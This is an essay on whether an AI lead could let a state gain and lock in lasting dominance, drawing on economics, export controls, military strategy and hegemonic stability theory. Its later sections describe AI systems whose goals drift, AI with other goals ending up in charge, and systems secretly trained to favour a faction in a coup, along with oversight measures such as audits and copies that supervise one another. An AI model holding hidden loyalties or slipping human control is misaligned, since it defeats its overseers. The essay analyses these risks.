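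Most other estimates are longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average gap of around three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured a gap of four to seven months for two slightly older Chinese models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis of 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare their models for questions they have seen. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* gives the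 widest range, 6 to 18 months.

These figures are all in months, and how large a capability gap a given lag creates depends on how fast AI is improving. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at the longest tasks, measured in human working time, that models could complete half of the time. That length was doubling every 5.5 months for closed models. Open models were about 4.4 months behind, so closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long. AI capability, unlike GDP, is already growing fast enough for a lag of a few months to matter. But Mozilla adds that either kind of model is good enough for tasks of up to about eight hours, which covers a large share of ordinary work.

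The lag is short given that China has only about a tenth of the world's computing power, which suggests that knowledge of how to build these models spreads quickly. The true gap may be wider than it looks because, as Raschka notes, American companies may have stronger models that they have not released. The gap could also grow if American companies kept their best models to themselves, since Chinese companies learn from the answers of American models.

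AI may also be speeding up its own development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied this at Anthropic for 11 weeks. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (summarised in Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent of the speed-up and found no obvious obstacle to further speed-up over the next year. But the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

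If the leader moves twice as fast, a follower three months behind is as far behind in capability as one six months behind used to be. At 1.4 times the old pace, three months would be like about four. But Chinese companies can use AI in their research too, and if they sped up by the same factor, their lag would shrink in months and stay the same in capability. The measured lag in months has changed little while the leaders have sped up, so the gap in capability has probably widened somewhat, though the estimates are too rough to show by how much.

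METR's report also shows that companies already try to slow imitation. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". Those developers include Anthropic's American competitors, so this kind of secrecy protects a company's lead more than its country's.

### Are governments trying to stop the spread?

American chip policy falls far short of the coordinated effort that Davidson's argument requires. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department tightened its rules to limit foreign countries' use of advanced chips through data centres located elsewhere, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access to AI chips* (2026). CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) adds that the rule requires licences for five more countries.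 But The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that the official in charge of export controls had pressed staff to approve sales of one of Nvidia's stronger chips faster. Later in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the government did not need to restrict older Nvidia chips any further, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported that the company had stopped the sales itself, despite having permission to make them.

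Chips are still the best thing for a leader to withhold. A rival can learn a training method from a published paper, but it cannot make an advanced chip without machines that very few companies know how to build. Export controls have limited China's computing power, but its models are no more than several months behind the leading ones, at least on public tests. The controls would matter more if growth came to depend on how many AI workers a country could run, because each one needs computing power.

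China also restricts exports of some of its own technology. In 2020 it began requiring companies to get a licence to export several AI technologies, including the kind of recommendation algorithm that TikTok uses. But Chinese companies still release strong models for anyone to download, so these rules don't block the main way other countries learn from Chinese AI.

### Would cheap AI labour prevent leapfrogging?

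A leader can also lose its place because high wages make a new technology unprofitable for its firms, as in the leapfrogging model. AI could remove that barrier if machines did the work at the same cost everywhere. In the earlier example, a unit of goods costs 1 to make with the old technology in either country. If an AI worker cost 1 an hour and made 2 units an hour, the new technology would cut the cost to 0.50 in both countries. Firms in both would switch, and the follower would get no head start.

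High wages might even lead firms to adopt AI sooner. Suppose a robot costs $40,000 a year to own and run. A firm would save $20,000 a year by using it to replace a worker who earns $60,000, but would lose $25,000 by replacing one who earns $15,000. The rich country would therefore automate first and gain the early experience that the follower gains in the original model.

But the cost of AI work also differs between countries, because it needs electricity, chips and, for physical tasks, robots. China can build power stations faster and make robots more cheaply, while the United States has far more chips. A country where AI work is cheap could leapfrog one where it is expensive, much as low-wage countries have leapfrogged high-wage ones. Old equipment would also still slow the adoption of new technology, since cheap AI labour doesn't make a firm any keener to scrap a factory that still works.

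### Could a lead in AI become a decisive military advantage?

A **decisive strategic advantage** is a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all the others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term in 2014 for advantages that would allow "complete world domination". *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) also requires that the holder could sustain its position indefinitely, which makes the advantage a form of lock-in. Davidson's economic route would take years and need not involve threats, while a military route might be faster.

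*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of military advantage. AI might give a state cyberweapons or drones that let it defeat rivals in most conflicts, while their nuclear weapons still deterred an all-out attack. Or it might stop those nuclear weapons from deterring an attack, for example by locating submarines and mobile launchers or by making missile defences work. Only the second level, which the paper calls a "strategic monopoly", would leave rivals at the leader's mercy.

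Using AI to stop other countries from catching up would be very hard. If a rival had 300 warheads and the leader could destroy or intercept 99 percent of them, three would still get through, and each could destroy a large part of a city. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks rivals could take countermeasures that even a superintelligent AI would struggle to overcome, and others who think spies would soon erase any lead. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) adds that AGI would not automatically give a state power. The state would have to find uses for it that worked and cost less than the alternatives.

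The closest precedent is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons, which lasted from 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. The United States had only about a dozen bombs in 1947, and its monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from tightening its control of eastern Europe or blockading West Berlin. Soviet spies had obtained the design of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied it.

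Unlike a nuclear weapon, very capable AI could speed up research on every other weapon. A four-year lead might therefore be long enough for the leading country to stop others from catching up, which the United States could not do in the 1940s. But the leader would still have to build and test the new weapons, and rivals could see some of that happening.

Rivals also have reasons to act before a lead is complete. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage any project that threatens to give a rival total dominance, first by cyberattack and, if necessary, by bombing data centres. They think this threat could deter such projects, much as the prospect of retaliation deters nuclear war. They note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered attacking China's nuclear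 programme in the early 1960s, though it carried out neither attack.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that an attack is likely at present. Many politicians still regard superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a project for long, and bombing a nuclear power's data centres would be extremely dangerous. They think a state would be more willing to attack if it could see its rival's AI rapidly improving itself. METR's estimate for Anthropic is far short of rapid self-improvement, but foreign governments would watch this kind of evidence.

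A leader could promise its rivals not to use AI to threaten their survival, but Patell and Guest explain why such a promise would be hard to believe. A public promise works because breaking it damages a country's reputation, but the gains from dominance might far outweigh that damage. The government that made the promise might also lose an election, or change its mind once it had the power. However, rivals would not be sure that dominance was possible or that the leader wanted it, so making them somewhat less afraid might be enough to prevent an attack.

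American strategists would resist a Chinese lead. CNAS advises the United States to rehearse when and how it might stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China develops it first.

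## Could AI remove the domestic causes of decline?

A leading power could stay ahead of every rival in AI and still decline for domestic reasons. Gilpin thought defence and consumption gradually crowd out investment, Kennedy blamed commitments that a state can no longer afford, Olson blamed interest groups, and Arrighi saw a turn from production to finance. AI could ease or worsen each of these problems.

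### The great-power trilemma

The historian Niall Ferguson, the Oxford doctoral researcher Lisa Klaassen and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt made a pessimistic case in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2026. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网 published a translation, *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文：AI被视为“帝国技术* (2026). The three argue that empires rarely fall to a rival. More often, defending their holdings uses up their money, the consent of their subjects or the loyalty of their elites. According to Infobae's *China, Estados Unidos y la carrera por un nuevo tipo de imperio* (2026), they think this process used to take a century or more but now runs at machine speed.

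Their main example is the battleship *Dreadnought*, which the British navy launched in 1906. It was the first battleship whose main guns were all large, and it made every older battleship obsolete, including Britain's own. Germany could now start almost level by building ships of the new kind, rather than having to match a fleet that Britain had built over decades. British naval spending nearly doubled between 1900 and 1914. A Liberal government was also taking on new social spending, including the old-age pensions that Parliament approved in 1908, and the same taxes had to pay for both.

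Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt draw a trilemma from cases like this. As 虎嗅网 summarises it, a great power that wants to lead in technology, keep its commitments around the world and give its citizens generous welfare can perhaps manage two of these but hardly all three. The contest between the United States and China may therefore depend on who can pay for it rather than who builds AGI first. Companies could copy older software at almost no cost, but the best AI models need ever more chips, electricity and capital.

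The *Dreadnought* is weaker evidence for the trilemma than it looks, because Britain paid for both the ships and the pensions, largely by taxing the rich more heavily after the "People's Budget" of 1909. It still had the world's largest navy in 1914, at a cost of only about 2 percent of national income. The two world wars did far more damage to its finances, raising government debt to about 249 percent of GDP by 1945. Britain then gave up most of its empire while it built a welfare state, which does fit the trilemma.

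In 2024 the United States spent about $881 billion on interest on government debt and $874 billion on defence. Niall Ferguson (2025), in *Ferguson's Law*, proposed that any great power that spends more on servicing its debt than on defence risks ceasing to be a great power. The Hoover Institution's *Ferguson's Law* (2026) lists Habsburg Spain, revolutionary France, the Ottoman Empire and Britain after the First World War as precedents, and notes that American interest payments had last exceeded defence spending in 1934.

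The United States became the world's leading power about a decade after that date, which fits the rule poorly. A country can also satisfy the rule by borrowing more. If the US government borrowed another $100 billion at 4 percent and spent it on weapons, defence spending would rise to $974 billion and interest to $885 billion, so the United States would satisfy the rule with a larger debt.

The economist Andrew Watt, replying to the *Foreign Affairs* essay, objects that debt in a country's own currency is not a crushing burden, and that it matters more whether the country has enough real resources to produce both weapons and goods for its citizens. Watt is right that the United States cannot run out of dollars, but creating dollars to pay its bills would push up prices if the economy were already at full capacity. The strain is also growing. The Financial Times' *Trump's empire of debt* reports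 that interest has risen from 1.5 percent of GDP in 2021 to more than 3 percent, and that the total deficit is nearly 6 percent.

Watt's distinction also shows where AI fits in the trilemma. Most American spending on AI is private. Segal puts federal spending on non-defence AI research at about $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, and private investment at more than $109 billion in 2024. Technological leadership therefore takes little tax money away from pensions. But data centres compete with houses and weapons factories for electricity, builders and engineers.

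### Could faster growth pay for everything?

Niall Ferguson says in Fortune (2026) that, without radical reform of pensions and health programmes, the only plausible escape is a "productivity miracle", and many investors expect AI to provide one. Faster growth would bring in more tax and shrink the debt relative to the economy.

Suppose a government has debt equal to 100 percent of GDP, pays 3 percent interest on it, and runs a deficit of 3 percent of GDP before interest payments. This is roughly the American position. The growth rates below include inflation.

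| | Growth | Interest rate | Debt a year later (share of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect from AI | 4% | 3% | 101.9% |
| AI speeds up growth | 7% | 3% | 99.1% |
| AI speeds up growth and raises interest rates | 7% | 6% | 101.9% |

In the last case, the miracle does not help with the debt. This case is realistic because companies that expect high profits borrow more, which tends to raise interest rates for everybody. The government would still gain for some years, since it pays the higher rate on its existing debt only as it replaces that debt.

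AI could also shift income from workers to the owners of machines. Payroll taxes, which fall only on wages, bring in about a third of American federal revenue. If machines replaced many workers, the economy could grow while this revenue shrank, and more people would need help from the state. A government could tax profits more heavily, but profits that companies can move abroad would be harder to tax than wages.

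### Would AI make an ageing country cheaper to run?

AI could do some of the work of people who retire. This would help China more than the United States, because China's workforce is shrinking while the American workforce is still growing slowly. If AI offset the effects of retirement everywhere, it could narrow the American lead.

Whether AI makes pensions affordable depends on how generous they become. Suppose that each worker produces 100 and each pensioner receives 50. With three workers per pensioner, each worker pays about 17. With two, each pays 25. If AI raised output per worker to a little over 108, workers could pay the 25 and keep as much as before. But if pensions rose in line with output, each worker would still pay a quarter of what they produced, however productive they became. US Social Security is closer to this second case, because a new pensioner's benefit rises with average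 wages.

Gilpin expected the same of consumption in general, since people who get richer come to expect more. Some of what they want is also hard to automate. Until robots can safely lift and wash a frail patient, nursing will take about as many hours as it does now, and nurses' pay will have to keep up with pay elsewhere. AI would therefore relieve the squeeze most if machines could do physical care and voters let benefits grow more slowly than the economy. The second condition is political, and AI would not obviously make it easier to meet.

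### Automated forces and the cost of commitments

Pay and benefits for service members take up about a fifth of the American defence budget. Automated forces could cut that cost, and they would put fewer soldiers in danger. Wars fought mostly by machines might therefore require less of the public, which may not support what the government wants to do abroad. Wertheim (2026) argues in *The End of Primacy Without Pain* that American foreign policy aims have grown more demanding while Americans have wanted more attention to domestic affairs.

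But cheaper weapons do not necessarily make defence cheaper. Suppose a drone does the work of a missile at a tenth of the price. If the leader and its rival both spend as much as before, each has ten times as many weapons and neither saves money. The leader would save money only if rivals could not copy the drones, or if both sides agreed to buy fewer. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, sees little sign of an arms-control agreement and thinks only money and physical limits now restrain the race.

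The leader may also have the most to lose from a new kind of weapon, as Britain did in 1906, because it owns the most equipment of the old kind. American aircraft carriers could become as vulnerable as pre-*Dreadnought* battleships, and replacing them would take factories as well as software. In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, Charles Ferguson (2026) thinks much depends on whether the United States and Europe can reverse the severe decline of their defence and manufacturing industries. A contest in cheap, mass-produced weapons would suit China better than the United States, because China manufactures far more.

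If AI made foreign commitments cheaper, a government might take on more of them, which would bring back Kennedy's problem of overstretch with a larger set of commitments. While a strong rival remains, AI seems more likely to change what the leader spends its defence money on than to reduce the total.

### Can AI speed up government?

Olson's interest groups win because each privilege costs any one citizen very little. If a privilege costs a country of 50 million people £50 million, each person loses £1, too little to justify spending an hour opposing it. In theory, AI could strengthen ordinary citizens against lobbies, because an assistant could read the bill, work out the cost and write to a legislator for a few pence. AI could also help officials process permits and tax returns faster.

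The lobbies could use the same tools, though, and they already know which officials to contact. Those officials could have to read thousands of machine-written objections to every new power line. Professions that control who may practice, such as medicine and law, could also persuade legislators to keep AI out of their work.

AI companies are becoming one of the most powerful interest groups. Segal cites OpenAI researchers who think it plausible that private spending on advanced AI exceeds the military research budget of nearly every country. The companies are also drawing closer to the state. In August 2026 Allison described an unusual alliance of Donald Trump, the socialist senator Bernie Sanders and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that wanted the government to become a major shareholder in leading AI firms. Owning shares would give the government a financial reason to protect these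 firms from new competitors, and Olson thought this kind of privilege slowed economic growth.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma*, Sebastian Mallaby describes a different three-way problem. Governments have to encourage innovation, prevent a security catastrophe and reassure an anxious public, and he thinks Washington's piecemeal measures fall short. AI is therefore adding to the work of slow governments before it has made them faster. Handling that work well might earn them some goodwill. The RAND paper by Mazarr and colleagues argues that states well suited to their era gain legitimacy at home, which could make reform easier.

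### Could the boom replace the turn to finance?

In Arrighi's account, investors in an ageing power can no longer find profitable production at home. AI eases this problem by giving American investors something new to build there. Allison, however, worries that the United States has bet too heavily on AI. By his figures, AI companies made up more than 40 percent of the value of the American stock market by June 2026 and accounted for 85 percent of the year's gains in the S&P 500 index. He thinks a crash could do more damage than those of 2000 and 2008, and that it would disrupt plans for defence spending and weaken confidence in American power.

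Ferguson (2026), in *Elon's Favorite Sci-Fi Prophet Was Wrong*, goes further but overstates the case by writing that a financial crisis "invariably" follows a feverish investment boom. The dotcom crash of 2000 caused only a mild recession, because investors had bought most of the shares with their own money. It still hurt federal revenue, which fell from about 20 percent of GDP in 2000 to about 16 percent in 2004, although tax cuts caused part of the drop. A similar fall today would more than double the gap between revenue and non-interest spending, so AI could cause the budget squeeze that its supporters expect it to relieve.

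### Could a government make itself permanent?

All these problems arise because governments depend on people, who pay the taxes, staff the army and change their minds. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) asked what could happen if that dependence ended. They assume AGI that does every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person, and conclude that it would then be feasible to build institutions that pursued the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They do not say that anyone is likely to do this.

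Governments have always found it hard to carry out their founders' intentions, because founding texts don't cover every question that comes up later. An AGI could learn in great detail what the founders wanted, and later officials could start up a saved copy of the original AGI and ask it what they would have wanted. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton instead of asking the Supreme Court what the American Constitution means.

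Computers can also store such a mind almost without error. Suppose each copy of a piece of data has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, and the computer uses the majority value. If the errors are independent, the chance of a wrong answer is about 1 in 3,400 with three copies and about 1 in 100,000 with five. Keeping copies on different continents guards against a fire or an earthquake destroying several at once.

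Loyal machines would then enforce the goals. Many coups succeed because soldiers join in or stand aside, and automated forces that shared the government's goals would do neither. The machines would also solve the succession problem, since they need never die. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan's view that changes of leader were the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But they also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would rule only four years longer without ageing. Most dictators evidently lose power for other reasons, so loyal forces would probably matter more than leaders who never died.

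They are less certain that the machines' goals would stay fixed. An AI has to keep learning in order to act competently, and what it learns might change its goals. An institution could regularly reset its AI systems, have fresh copies supervise experienced ones, and let many copies vote on hard cases. If these measures were not enough, it could ban troubling ideas or stop technological progress.

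A state with a strong rival could not safely stop progress. Hitler's planned thousand-year empire lasted twelve years because other countries defeated it. Finnveden and colleagues assume an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance. Fixed institutions could therefore help a hegemon stay in place, but it would first have to outgrow or disarm its rivals. Such institutions could also worsen some domestic problems, because a permanent constitution would also make permanent any privileges that interest groups had written into it.

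### From a temporary lead to a permanent one

MacAskill thinks that a government could secure its position forever in stages. If its leaders could almost certainly hold power for ten years, they could use that time to secure another twenty, then use the twenty to secure forty, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". After five such periods, the government would have lasted 310 years.

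The argument works only if each period is safer than the one before. If every period carried a 10 percent risk of losing power, the government would have a 59 percent chance of surviving five periods, a 35 percent chance of surviving ten and almost no chance of surviving fifty. If the risk started at 10 percent and halved each period, its chance of lasting indefinitely would be about 81 percent. MacAskill expects the risk to fall because AI would improve surveillance and forecasting, and because new inventions would eventually stop upsetting the balance of power. But technology would be changing fastest in the early periods, so the risk might well rise then.

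A lead in space is a nearer example of an advantage that a state might try to make permanent. SpaceX's Starship rocket could give the United States about 99 percent of the world's launch capacity, and Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discussed in a Forethought podcast whether the country could then "pull up the ladder" by keeping rivals out of space. Rivals could fight back, for example by jamming, and would probably do so early if they thought they were about to be shut out.

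In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a response on Overcoming Bias to MacAskill's earlier book, the economist Robin Hanson objects that lock-in would require one power to keep its values stable, take over and impose its will everywhere. He thinks this would require a single AI to improve itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind, which he considers unlikely. MacAskill's later essay relies on a country or an alliance instead of a single AI, but its argument still depends on growth so fast that a small lead soon becomes decisive, so Hanson's doubt about speed still applies.

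### What could go wrong inside the hegemon?

AI systems might not share the government's goals, and Finnveden and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how to guarantee that they would. The researchers think a dominant institution would face an easier problem, because it could use AI no more capable than people and test it for as long as it liked. But a state has to become dominant first, and it would have little time for testing while racing a rival. If it failed to solve the problem, Finnveden and colleagues expect that AI systems with other goals would probably end up in charge.

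The ruling group might also split over what to make permanent. Politicians normally accept losing an argument because they may win the next one, so a permanent decision gives each faction more reason to fight. Finnveden and colleagues think reaching agreement would be a much bigger obstacle than cost. They suggest that factions or countries could jointly design AI systems to enforce a compromise. MacAskill thinks two countries could even make a treaty permanent this way, which would lock in a balance of power instead of a hegemon. But each side would have to verify the goals of the other's AI systems by examining their internal workings, which researchers cannot yet do reliably.

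A small faction could also use AI to take over the state. The LessWrong essay *Here Are The Pathways* lists several ways, including AI systems openly loyal to one person and systems secretly trained to favour a particular group. Such a coup would need far fewer accomplices than past ones, because automated troops would refuse orders only if somebody had designed them to. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to seize power from Mikhail Gorbachev, but their attempt collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament.

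After a successful coup, the country might still have the strongest navy and the largest economy, and long-cycle writers would measure its naval power as before. But its citizens would have lost their previous system of government. The country would no longer have the open society that Modelski thought a leader needed, although that might matter less for innovation if AI did the research. MacAskill expects the outcome of such a coup to be especially bad because people who seize that kind of power are more likely than others to be cruel.

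Secret loyalties in AI systems are easier to find if outside experts can audit the systems, and a coup is harder if courts, legislators and several agencies must all approve how the government uses AI. But every additional approval gives somebody a chance to delay a decision or bargain for a favour. A hegemon that adopted these protections would therefore keep some of the slowness that Olson blamed for decline.

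## What order would a lasting AI hegemon provide?

A state that kept its lead permanently would set the terms for all other countries. They would care more about what it supplied, what it charged and whether it could cut them off than about how it had won. Kindleberger, who started hegemonic stability theory, listed the jobs a leading country does for the world economy, and most of them have counterparts in AI.

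### Kindleberger's list, translated

Kindleberger thought a leading country had to keep its market fairly open to other countries' goods, lend abroad for the long term even in bad times, and provide emergency loans in a crisis. He also expected it to set standards of conduct and carry more than its share of the cost. He had seen a leading country do these jobs. According to *A Really Big Question* (Cohen, 2008), Kindleberger and two other young officials drafted the proposal that became the Marshall Plan, under which the United States gave western Europe about $13 billion after the Second World War.

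Some of these benefits are public goods, which reach everybody. Others are for members only, like a subscription television channel, because the supplier can exclude people even though sharing costs it little. If a benefit is scarce and the supplier can withhold it, the supplier can use it to put pressure on others.

| Kindleberger's function | Counterpart in AI | What kind of good? |
|---|---|---|
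| Long-term lending | Access to models and compute | Open-weight models are public, closed models are for members, and compute is a means of pressure |
| Standards of conduct | Safety standards | Mostly public |
| Emergency loans | Help after an AI accident or attack | Warnings and software fixes can be public, but engineers and compute go to chosen partners |
| An open market | A market for others' goods | For members, or a means of pressure |

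Once people download an open-weight model, its developer cannot take it back, but a company that runs a closed model on its own computers can cut off a customer at any time. Compute gives the leader the most leverage over access, because a chip in use by a foreign hospital is unavailable to a company at home. Kindleberger wanted leaders to keep lending when credit was scarce, so the equivalent test for an AI leader is whether it would keep supplying compute during a shortage.

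Safety standards that stop AI systems from escaping human control or helping terrorists make a pathogen would make every country safer, including those that did nothing to enforce them. But the leader could write the standards to suit its own companies, or cite safety to justify keeping the strongest models to itself. Segal adds that the companies could set standards before governments do, which would limit what governments could later require.

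**Emergency response.** The closest financial precedent is the Federal Reserve's swap lines, through which it lends dollars to other central banks. INET's *Charles Kindleberger, the dollar system and financial crises* describes a proposal during the 2008 crisis to make these loans unlimited, as Kindleberger had recommended thirty years earlier. The loans steadied the whole financial system, but the Federal Reserve chose which central banks could get them.

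A leader may also prefer to keep a danger secret. In 2017 the WannaCry attack hit computers in about 150 countries. It exploited a flaw in Windows that the US National Security Agency had found and kept for its own use until hackers stole and published its tools. A state with the best AI would find many more such flaws, and it could either warn everybody about each one or keep it as a weapon.

A hegemon can provide a market for other countries' goods, which they would need to earn the money to pay for AI. If the leader's robots made nearly everything cheaply at home, those countries might have little to sell it except energy, minerals and land for data centres. Access to its market is also the easiest benefit to withhold, because a government can put a tariff on one country's goods and not another's.

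### Benevolent and coercive leaders

Kindleberger described a benevolent leader, while Gilpin and the political scientist Stephen Krasner described one that serves its own interests. A self-interested leader can threaten to cut off trade or investment to make other countries share the costs. In *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, Gowa reports that critics also challenged the assumption that a hegemon supplies public goods. If it can exclude other countries from what it provides, free riding is not much of a problem, and it can charge them for access.

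*Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System* calls these the "carrot" and "stick" versions, and its model gives one reason why a leader might seldom use the stick. If a small country breaks the rules of a shared currency system by devaluing, the large country could devalue in response. But that would disrupt the system further, and the large country would bear most of the cost because it has the biggest economy. It therefore tends to tolerate the cheating.

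A similar constraint limits American pressure over AI today, because American companies lose sales when Washington blocks chip exports. A leader that could make nearly everything for itself would lose much less by cutting other countries off, so it could threaten them more freely.

### Could a group of countries do the job?

Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, argued that a hegemon is only one way to supply public goods and that its decline can leave the world better off.

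Suppose four countries would benefit from a programme to test dangerous AI models. A basic programme costs 60 and is worth 100 to them in total. An advanced version costs 40 more and is worth another 50. Each country's benefit is proportional to the size of its economy.

| | One country has 70% of the combined economy, the others 10% each | One country has 40%, the others 20% each |
|---|---|---|
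| Who pays | The largest country alone | All four, in proportion to size |
| Which programme | Basic | Basic and advanced |
| Largest country's net gain | 70 − 60 = 10 | 60 − 40 = 20 |
| Each other country's net gain | 10 − 0 = 10 | 30 − 20 = 10 |
| Total net gain | 40 | 50 |

In the first case, the dominant country pays for the basic programme while the small countries free ride. It stops there because the advanced programme would cost it 40 and bring it only 35. After its decline, the basic programme costs 60 but is worth only 40 to the largest country, so no country will pay for it alone and the others can no longer free ride. If all four cooperate, they can afford the advanced programme, but if they don't, they all get nothing. Snidal's argument therefore shows only that decline could help.

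Cooperation is easiest in what the economist Thomas Schelling called a "k-group", a group small enough that each member will contribute only if the others do. In the example, any two of the smaller countries could ruin the basic programme by leaving, because it would then be worth no more than 60 to the other two, so each has a reason to stay. *Hegemons, Leaders and Followers* reaches a similar result with formal games in which several leaders jointly supply public goods and followers find it worthwhile to stop free riding. Stone, Slantchev and London found in *Choosing How to Cooperate* that a smaller leader tends to build broader coalitions.

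For AI safety, the smallest useful group might have only two members, because American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the strongest models. But *Hegemonic stability theory* points out that rivals care about relative gains as well as absolute ones. The United States might refuse a safety agreement that benefited both countries but helped China catch up, and China might refuse one that froze the American lead.

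### Do the institutions outlast the leader?

The political scientist Robert Keohane named hegemonic stability theory in 1980 but did not believe it. His *The demand for international regimes* (1982) explains why countries want regimes, which are agreed sets of principles, rules and procedures on some subject. Negotiating one framework is easier than negotiating dozens of separate agreements. A regime also gives members information about who is keeping promises, and they gain less from cheating when others can retaliate on a different issue. In *After Hegemony* (1984) he argued that countries would therefore keep useful institutions going after the leader that built them had weakened.

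The evidence after 1970 seemed to support Keohane. *Hegemonic stability theory* reports that the American share of the industrial countries' output fell from 58 percent in 1953 to 40 percent in 1970, yet world trade kept growing faster than output. But the American share then stayed at about 40 percent until 1986, so the institutions never had to survive without a strong leader. Strange said at the time that a book called *After Hegemony* should have been about the distant future, and Keohane later conceded the point.

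Institutions have also weakened when the leading country turned against them. The United States blocked new judges for the World Trade Organization's appeal court, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. The organization still exists, but a government that loses a case can now avoid the result by appealing to a court that has no judges.

Keohane accepted that a regime needs powerful members to punish violations. No comparable regime governs AI yet, so an AI hegemon would design one rather than inherit it.

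### What do the United States and China offer now?

In January 2025 Trump made it American policy to sustain "global AI dominance". That July, his administration's AI Action Plan proposed exporting a complete package of chips, models, software and standards to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance", which would make the package a good available only to members. The Biden administration had also issued a rule that sorted countries by how many chips they could buy, with allies in the top tier, but Trump dropped it before it took effect.

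Companies and foreign governments still have to negotiate each sale of American AI. Mark Kennedy (2026), in *America's AI Problem Isn't Technology—It's Thinking Too Transactionally*, contrasts this with the Marshall Plan, NATO and the post-war monetary system, which gave other countries something they could rely on. He thinks American agencies should pay for AI exports through a repeatable process, as China did when it sold developing countries telecommunications networks together with the financing.

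American policy can also turn quickly from export promotion to restriction. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) names Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil as the five countries in November's licence rule. The rule targets China, but it also shows these countries that Washington can decide who uses the equipment on their territory.

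Trump has repeatedly rejected international rules for AI. At the United Nations in September he refused any "globalist scheme" to control it, according to *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026), from China's state news agency, Xinhua. He also said that the United States would lead safely and that the Justice Department would watch AI closely. On November 19 he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI had some "bad elements" that needed careful management. Reports of his next sentence differ. Business Standard, carrying a Bloomberg report, quotes him as opposing "robust" regulation, while Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) quotes the word as "globalist". "Globalist" fits his September speech better, and it would leave more room for American rules at home.

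China presents itself as the cooperative power. At the Shenzhen meeting, Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). In July he had announced a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Xinhua's *Riding the wave of innovation* (Xiong, 2026) calls "a public good". The Chinese official who chaired the preparatory talks for Shenzhen said members had reached an important consensus on AI (AsiaOne, *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says*, 2026). But the United States was a member too, and its president rejected global regulation two days later, so the consensus cannot have committed anyone to much.

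Curtis (2026) argues in *Americans Are Losing The Long Game*, an essay with Ian Klaus of the Carnegie Endowment, that China is building institutions and infrastructure to project power over decades, while American politics runs on two-year election cycles. But a new institution is a modest achievement unless it can inspect a laboratory or stop a dangerous project. Neither superpower has offered others that much control over its own AI.

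Middle powers have tried to act without the United States and China. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026) reported that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. Neither the United States nor China signed, and the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did sign, so the group that could supply AI safety includes companies, which Snidal's theory of cooperation among states leaves out. Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a framework with independent oversight, according to *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (Al Jazeera, November 2026).

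| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Best models | Mostly closed, so companies can withdraw access | Mostly open-weight, so users can keep a copy |
| Compute | Most of the world's supply, which it sells to approved buyers | Too little to share much |
| International rules | Rejects global regulation | Supports global talks, with few binding commitments so far |
| Pressure in 2025 | Paused intelligence-sharing with Ukraine for about a week to push it towards peace talks | Required licences for rare-earth exports, which halted some foreign car factories |
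| Market for others' goods | Buys far more than it sells, but raised its tariffs to the highest level since the 1930s | Sold about $1.2 trillion more goods than it bought in 2025 |
| Checks on the government at home | Elections, courts and a free press, though policy can change sharply every four years | Steadier policy, but no opposition party or independent court to challenge it |
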